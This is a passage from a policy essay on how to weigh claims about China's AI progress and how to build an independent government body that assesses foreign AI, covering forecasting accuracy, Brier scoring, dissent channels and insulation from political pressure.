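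Disclosure is also of limited use to a reader. Nvidia's interest in China is public. Lim (2025) reported that Huang valued the Chinese AI market at about $50 billion and that the company expected to lose $5.5 billion from blocked sales. This is a reason to check Huang's argument, but it doesn't show whether he is right.

### Checks a reader can run

1. Write down the speaker's estimate and preferred policy each time, with the date and audience. In about a week in late 2025, Huang told a Washington conference that America was "well ahead today", told the Financial Times that China was "going to win", and then issued a statement putting China "nanoseconds behind". The second is a forecast, but the first and third cannot both describe the same lead. He wanted American companies to face fewer obstacles throughout. If the estimate changes and the policy doesn't, the estimate is probably not the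 reason for the policy. If the estimate changes just when the speaker wants something new, there is even more reason for suspicion.

2. Ask what size of gap would change the speaker's mind. If China is close behind, Nvidia can argue that export controls have failed, and Anthropic that they have loopholes. If China is far behind, Nvidia can argue that sales are safe, and Anthropic that the controls are working. Measuring the gap will not settle their dispute. They need evidence of what Chinese companies do with extra chips, and of whether Huawei grows faster without American competition.

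3. See whether the people who agree gain from the same policy. Huang says that chip bans push China to develop its own industry, and so do the experts in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. Nvidia and Beijing would both like the United States to relax its controls, so their agreement adds little. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls began, which anyone can verify.

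4. Give extra weight to statements that cost the speaker something. Moonshot AI's admission that K3 trailed two American models was worth more than praise from its fans. According to Anthropic, Chinese AI executives say that export controls are holding them back, while Chinese officials call the controls futile. The executives' statements are more convincing because they give Washington a reason to keep the controls, though an executive who is asking investors for money may also exaggerate a shortage.

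5. Find out who paid for the message, and treat a missing answer as missing. An undisclosed sponsor is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not show which company was behind the post.

6. Run the same checks on people who call a threat exaggerated. They may work for a company that sells to China, a government that wants restrictions lifted or a group that campaigns for regulation. People's Daily Online was right that an industry group had an interest in frightening Americans, but it did not mention that its own government had an interest in reassuring them.

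## Setting up an assessment body that stays honest

A government that sets export controls or plans cyber defences needs people who follow foreign AI continuously, rather than checking one claim at a time. They will eventually reach a conclusion that a minister, a general or a company dislikes. Whether they can report it depends on who appoints and dismisses them, who pays them, what information they may see, what they must publish, who may dissent and how their work is scored.

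CAISI, UK AISI and the US intelligence agencies each do part of this job now.

| | CAISI | UK AISI | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The administration chooses the director | Civil servants in the science ministry run it | The president can dismiss the director of national intelligence at any time |
| Money | Congress, through NIST | Parliament, through the ministry | Congress, in mostly secret budgets |
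| Access | Released Chinese models; some unreleased American ones, by agreement | The same | Spies, intercepts and satellites, plus public material |
| Publication | When it chooses | When it chooses | One public threat report a year; most other work is secret |
| Dissent | None in its reports on Chinese models | None in its reports on Chinese models | Agencies can record dissents |
| Public score for past forecasts | None | None | None |

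### Who appoints and who can dismiss

In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which drafts the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, examined whether Venezuela's government was working with the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had asserted a link to justify deporting Venezuelans without the usual hearings. The analysts found no coordination. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* reports that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, asked them to "rethink" the assessment. The analysts kept their main conclusion.

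After a declassified version came out in May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and the deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years of experience. PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* reports that Gabbard's office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples. The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reports that Gabbard also moved the council out of the CIA and into her own office.

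CSIS points out that officials can have legitimate reasons to ask for a new assessment, such as new evidence. But in an email published by the New York Times, Kent wanted the text rewritten so that nobody could use it against Gabbard or Trump, which is not a reason to think the analysts were wrong. The timing doesn't prove that the memo caused the dismissals, but other analysts could still conclude that an unwelcome finding might get them fired.

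The CIA stopped writing assessments jointly with the council later that year, which reduced the number of reports combining the agencies' views. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA has recently resumed work on some joint assessments. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and the acting director removed about 50 people in under a week, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as her permanent successor by 51 votes to 47, on party lines (*Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence*, ABC News, 2026).

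There is some evidence that analysts feel the pressure. The CIA's ombudsman surveys staff every year, and the number worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). But the agency has not published the results, and because the survey is voluntary, worried employees may have been more likely to answer. Representative Jim Himes told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write on controversial topics. Himes has a political interest in making this claim, since he is a Democrat and his party is preparing investigations of the agencies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*.

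CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns left within a week of taking the job in April 2026. According to Сизов (2026), in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, sources told the Washington Post that officials had pushed Burns out over past work at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment and its joint tests of Kimi K3 within days of Fall's departure, so the technical staff evidently kept working. But an acting head with another full-time job is badly placed to resist a commerce secretary who wants a result softened or held back.

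British ministers do not hire or fire individual civil servants, which gives the staff of UK AISI more protection than political appointees have. Ministers can still reorganise the institute or change its purpose, as they did in 2025 when they renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute.

Australia went further with a 1977 law that made its Office of National Assessments an independent agency answering to the prime minister and barred anyone from dictating its conclusions. But a parliamentary inquiry later found that the office abruptly became more certain about Iraq's weapons in September 2002, while the defence ministry's analysts remained more cautious. Legal independence protects assessors who give an unwelcome answer, but it does much less to prevent mistakes.

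An AI assessor could reasonably serve a fixed term that overlaps two administrations and be dismissed only for misconduct or incapacity, and whoever dismissed the assessor would have to send Congress the reasons. American courts might not uphold limits on the president's power to dismiss officials, but a requirement to give reasons would be easier to defend. That requirement would also have made Gabbard's office supply the missing examples.

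### Who pays

A government can also silence an assessor by closing the office. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, compared American military strength with that of rivals to find each side's advantages and weaknesses. The public argument about the missile gap lacked this kind of comparison. On 13 March 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, its staff reassigned and its contracts cancelled, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). That October the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored it with a lower rank and a smaller budget.

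CNAS (2025), which urged the Pentagon to reconsider the closure, reported that the office had about a dozen staff and roughly $20 million a year for research. Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years, fairly, that the office paid for studies of doubtful value, including about $1 million of contracts with one academic, Stefan Halper. The secure funding that lets assessors say unpopular things also lets them do poor work for a long time.

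Congress can require an office to exist but cannot always keep it strong. The law requires the Pentagon to have an independent office that oversees weapons tests, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in May 2025 and said this would save $300 million a year (Bloomberg Government, *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office*, 2025). Congress's auditors later found that the reorganisation had "reduced DOT&E's capacity to oversee" testing, as quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The Pentagon also stopped publishing the office's reports in August 2026, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

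Congress also closed an assessor of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment. The office's board was split evenly between the parties, but in 1995 a new Republican majority that considered the office wasteful and hostile ended its funding.

Another weakness is that CAISI's funding comes through the Commerce Department, which has its own stake in how strong Chinese models look. Multi-year funding for an office outside the department would reduce the problem, but moving the office would separate the testers from NIST's measurement experts.

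### Access, publication and dissent

CAISI and UK AISI can usually test a Chinese model only after its developer releases it to the public. They can test some American models before release because the companies let them. This gives the companies some leverage, since a company that dislikes a result can take longer to share its next model.

Intelligence agencies can look for unreleased models, but they can publish little of what they find. Combining their findings with test results from released models requires people with security clearances who also understand model testing, and those people are scarce and expensive.

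Assessors have to keep the questions in held-out tests secret, but they can publish the test date, the settings, every score, including unflattering ones, and the range of uncertainty. Timing matters as much as content, because an official who can choose when to release an assessment may publish a result that supports the government's policy within days and delay an awkward one for months. Banco and Landay report that lawmakers briefly stopped receiving intelligence reports from Gabbard's office after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused the lawmakers of leaking. A fixed schedule set by law would make such gaps harder to create and easier to notice.

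Intelligence agencies have better rules for recording dissent than CAISI does. Even the disputed Venezuela memo recorded that FBI analysts disagreed in part. CAISI's reports on Chinese models give a single view, although its testers could reasonably disagree about how to weight cyber security against mathematics. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for a government AGI project. Managers would have to resolve each objection, and a stand-in would argue the case so that the objector could stay anonymous. The proposal concerns safety risks, but it would also suit capability estimates. Such a channel could produce a document like the August 1960 missile estimate, which had 36 dissenting footnotes. Requiring each dissenter to give a number and a reason would discourage objections that only protect a budget.

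### What makes forecasts more accurate

Freedom from pressure is useful only if the assessors are good at the work. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, provides the most direct evidence of analysts' skill. It compares the probabilities analysts gave in 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mostly on the Middle East and Africa, with what happened. The analysts were good at telling which events would happen, and their probabilities accounted for about three quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

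The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their stated probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on questions that mattered more for policy. This is encouraging for anyone who expects professional analysts to exaggerate. But Mandel and Barnes studied one small organisation that required its analysts to write down probabilities as numbers, and Barnes had been a manager there. Political forecasts about the Middle East may also be a poor guide to forecasts about a technology that changes every few months.

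The American government funded a larger test from 2011 to 2015, when its intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran a tournament in which rival university teams forecast the answers to about 500 questions about world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and combined their forecasts. It randomly assigned many of them to work alone or in teams, and with or without training. The project beat the control group by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent.

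*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), by the consultancy Arb Research, found that much of the popularly claimed 30 per cent advantage of amateur "superforecasters" over intelligence analysts with access to secrets came from how the two groups' forecasts were combined. When both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, they did about equally well. That still suggests that secrets added less than one might expect on such questions.

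Skilled forecasters can also be badly wrong about AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. An assessment body staffed only by good general forecasters might have underestimated both Chinese and American progress.

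Intelligence agencies have put more faith in structured techniques, which are fixed procedures for thinking through a problem. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list every plausible explanation, mark which evidence is inconsistent with each, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Analysts using it on Iraq's aluminium tubes would have compared the evidence against the tubes being for rockets with the evidence against their being for centrifuges.

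Tests of the technique have been disappointing. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with a known correct set of probabilities. Those trained in the technique were slightly less accurate than those who used their own methods. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts using the technique skipped some of its steps, and that the evidence on whether it reduced bias was mixed. In an earlier experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) found that it reduced bias only among those with no experience of intelligence work.

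Simple arithmetic helped far more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that competing explanations added up to 100 per cent, then averaged across analysts, the error fell by 61 per cent. The exercises were short and artificial, and a table of hypotheses may still be useful because it shows a reviewer which alternatives an analyst never considered. But an agency with limited time would probably gain more from averaging several independent estimates than from sending everyone on a course about hypotheses.

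### Scoring forecasts

Someone has to score assessors' forecasts to learn who is accurate. Suppose one assessor gives an 80 per cent chance that a Chinese model will match a named US model on a named test within six months, and another gives 40 per cent. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

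| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 40% | (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16 |

This rule rewards honesty. If an assessor believes the true probability is q but reports p, the penalty to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The assessor's stated probability affects only the first term, which is smallest, at zero, when p equals q. An assessor who privately believes the probability is 40 per cent can expect a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 40 per cent, and 0.40 for reporting 80 per cent to get attention.

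One result is weak evidence about an assessor. If 40 per cent is the right probability, the exaggerator still gets the better score on any single question 40 per cent of the time. Over ten such questions with independent outcomes, the exaggerator would come out ahead only about 5 per cent of the time and tie about 11 per cent. Within a year or two, a body that makes ten forecasts a year on separate subjects could therefore start to learn whether its assessors exaggerate.

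People who know they will be scored may avoid hard questions, so someone else should choose the questions. Comparing total scores from easy and hard question sets is also unfair. American intelligence agencies ran a secret prediction market for their staff from 2010 to 2020, but the public cannot look up how accurate the agencies' published judgments have been. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a scored list of forecasts about Chinese models. Both mainly measure existing models, which is a different skill from forecasting.

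A Brier score also doesn't show whether an assessor errs towards alarm, since overestimates and underestimates both raise it. That takes a count of directions. If an unbiased assessor's errors are independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that eight estimates are all too high is

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256

A reader who would have been equally suspicious of eight underestimates should double the probability from 1 in 256 to 1 in 128. Picking out the worst record after the fact also exaggerates the evidence, because someone who checks 20 unbiased assessors has about a 7.5 per cent chance of finding at least one with eight overestimates out of eight.

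The assessment body also needs to sort the estimates before counting them. From 1960 to 1961, American agencies made estimates of how many missiles the Soviets would have in mid-1961. These were all too high, but they rested on the same assumptions, so they amount to little more than one error repeated. The agencies' longer-range forecasts from 1963 to 1966 were all too low. Pooling the two periods might make the agencies look unbiased, when they had been badly wrong in opposite directions.

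### Caution without a higher estimate

People often defend an inflated estimate as prudence, on the grounds that it is better to prepare for a threat that never comes than to miss one that does. This confuses how likely a threat is with how much to spend on it. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it pays on average when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a precaution costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 100, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 10 per cent. A government whose honest estimate is 20 per cent already has good reason to act, so nobody needs to inflate the estimate to 80 per cent.

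Inflating the probability does harm because officials use one estimate for many decisions. Suppose a crash programme costing 60 would prevent the same loss of 100 as the cheap precaution. At a probability of 20 per cent, the programme would save only 20 on average, which is less than it costs. If an assessor reports 80 per cent to make sure the government takes the cheap precaution, the crash programme also appears worthwhile, and the government may spend 60 for an average benefit of 20.

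In AI, a cheap precaution might be to fix software flaws early in case Chinese open-weight models soon become good at exploiting them. An official could support that even if they thought the threat was unlikely, and still want strong evidence before supporting something as expensive as an AGI Manhattan Project.

The rule needs some care. A precaution that prevents only half the loss is worth taking only when the probability is above 20 per cent, instead of 10. One that frightens a rival into racing may raise the probability of the threat it was meant to guard against. And a government might reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe it could not recover from. Politicians should make these arguments openly, as arguments about C and L, and the assessor should not change p because of them.

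An advocate who can't inflate the probability may inflate the loss, which is usually harder to check. Losses from a war or a takeover of the electricity grid could be almost any number. Publishing all three figures at least lets critics challenge whichever one is inflated.

### Faster publication and joint tests

In June 2026 CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. By then the department had published only three, all weeks or months after release and after the technical work was finished. An early official figure would compete with headlines like "China just erased America's AI lead". The department has since sped up, and CAISI and UK AISI published their cyber tests of Kimi K3 in a week.

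Three days would still have been too short for much of that work, and a full assessment had to wait for K3's weights. The department would also have to keep staff and chips on standby. A tight deadline makes mistakes like those that came from writing the 2002 Iraq estimate in three weeks more likely, and officials rarely correct a first number as prominently as they announce it. A more realistic rule would require a short notice within 72 hours that lists what the testers have and haven't tried, then a full assessment by a fixed date. Urgent warnings can go to officials separately. A system that American agencies set up in 1959 for critical messages cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one in its first year, according to a declassified history cited by Hastings-Woodhouse.

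The proposed subject is also a weakness, because someone whose task is to describe a model's national security risks will usually find some. CNAS wants assessors to concentrate on what Chinese systems can do, because rankings cause complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. That is right for cyber defence, where an attack does the same damage whether or not an American model could do better, but it is not enough for export controls, whose supporters and opponents argue about the size of the lead. A useful report would include both the model's capabilities and the size of the lead, along with the tasks the model failed.

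CNAS also recommends monthly meetings at which the United States and a core group of allies would share what they know about Chinese AI. Testing together spreads the cost and makes it harder for one government to hide a result. But allies often share tools, questions and assumptions, so their errors may be correlated. If two testers each estimate a lag with a typical error of two months, averaging their estimates reduces the error to 1.4 months when their errors are independent, but only to 1.9 months when the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

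The allies would learn more if each tested separately and recorded its results before comparing them with the others'. This costs more than sharing one set of tests, and it can delay publication. Including a country that sells neither frontier models nor advanced chips would also help, though few such countries have the necessary staff and computers.

### Fixed tests and second teams

An assessment body can easily commit to a list of tests in advance, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, but the list can still be slanted, and it goes out of date as models approach full marks. Replacing tests makes results harder to compare, as happened when CAISI dropped abstract reasoning from its assessment of GLM-5.2. If the body keeps some old tests alongside the new ones for two or three rounds, it can see how much of an apparent change came from the tests.

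Testers can prove that they chose the list in advance without revealing it. They would publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of the list. The code reveals nothing useful about a long list, but changing even one word afterwards would produce a different code. An agency could still commit to several lists and reveal only the one it likes, so it would have to publish one code per assessment and account for every code.

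A second team can find errors that members of the first team all share, but adding one roughly doubles the work, and there may not be enough qualified people. As Team B showed, the choice of members can also settle the conclusion in advance. A fairer method would have believers and doubters each nominate half of each team, with members disclosing their investments and employers. Both teams would get the same evidence and enough senior staff to argue as equals. They would also have to agree beforehand on a few questions whose answers will later be known, and give probabilities for them.

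Using two teams would not make them agree about what Beijing wants, because few observable events would settle that question. It could also give a weak minority view the same standing as a strong consensus. Publishing both teams' scores a year later would partly correct that, if the public was still interested.

### A unit that tracks foreign progress

Several proposals would make a government body permanently responsible for tracking rivals' AI. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a report on China's AI companies and resources twice a year, and the Energy Department to secretly test Chinese models for dangerous abilities. Hastings-Woodhouse would create a "Geopolitics Division" inside a government AGI project to track adversaries' progress and prepare responses to events such as a rival building AGI or stealing a model.

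Specialists who stay for years can build records of past estimates, notice when a claim changes and keep in touch with people who read Chinese. Such a unit could be small, judging by the Office of Net Assessment's $20 million budget, though buying chips for tests would add to that. A twice-yearly report would also give readers a series of estimates to compare, so they wouldn't have to rely on whatever number appeared after the latest AI release.

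A unit that studies only a foreign threat has an interest in that threat seeming serious. If Chinese AI fell far behind, Congress might reasonably ask why it was still funding the unit. The conflict of interest would be worse inside an AGI project, where evidence that nobody else was racing would undermine the whole project's budget. If the same people also plan the response, they may come to favour estimates that fit their plans.

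The unit could avoid some of this by assessing American and Chinese progress together, as net assessment was designed to do, so that its work would be needed whichever country was ahead. It could also sit outside any agency that builds AI or regulates chips, and have outsiders such as Congress's auditors score its forecasts. A separate unit would have less access to companies and secrets, and its small size would make it as easy to close as the Office of Net Assessment was in March 2025.
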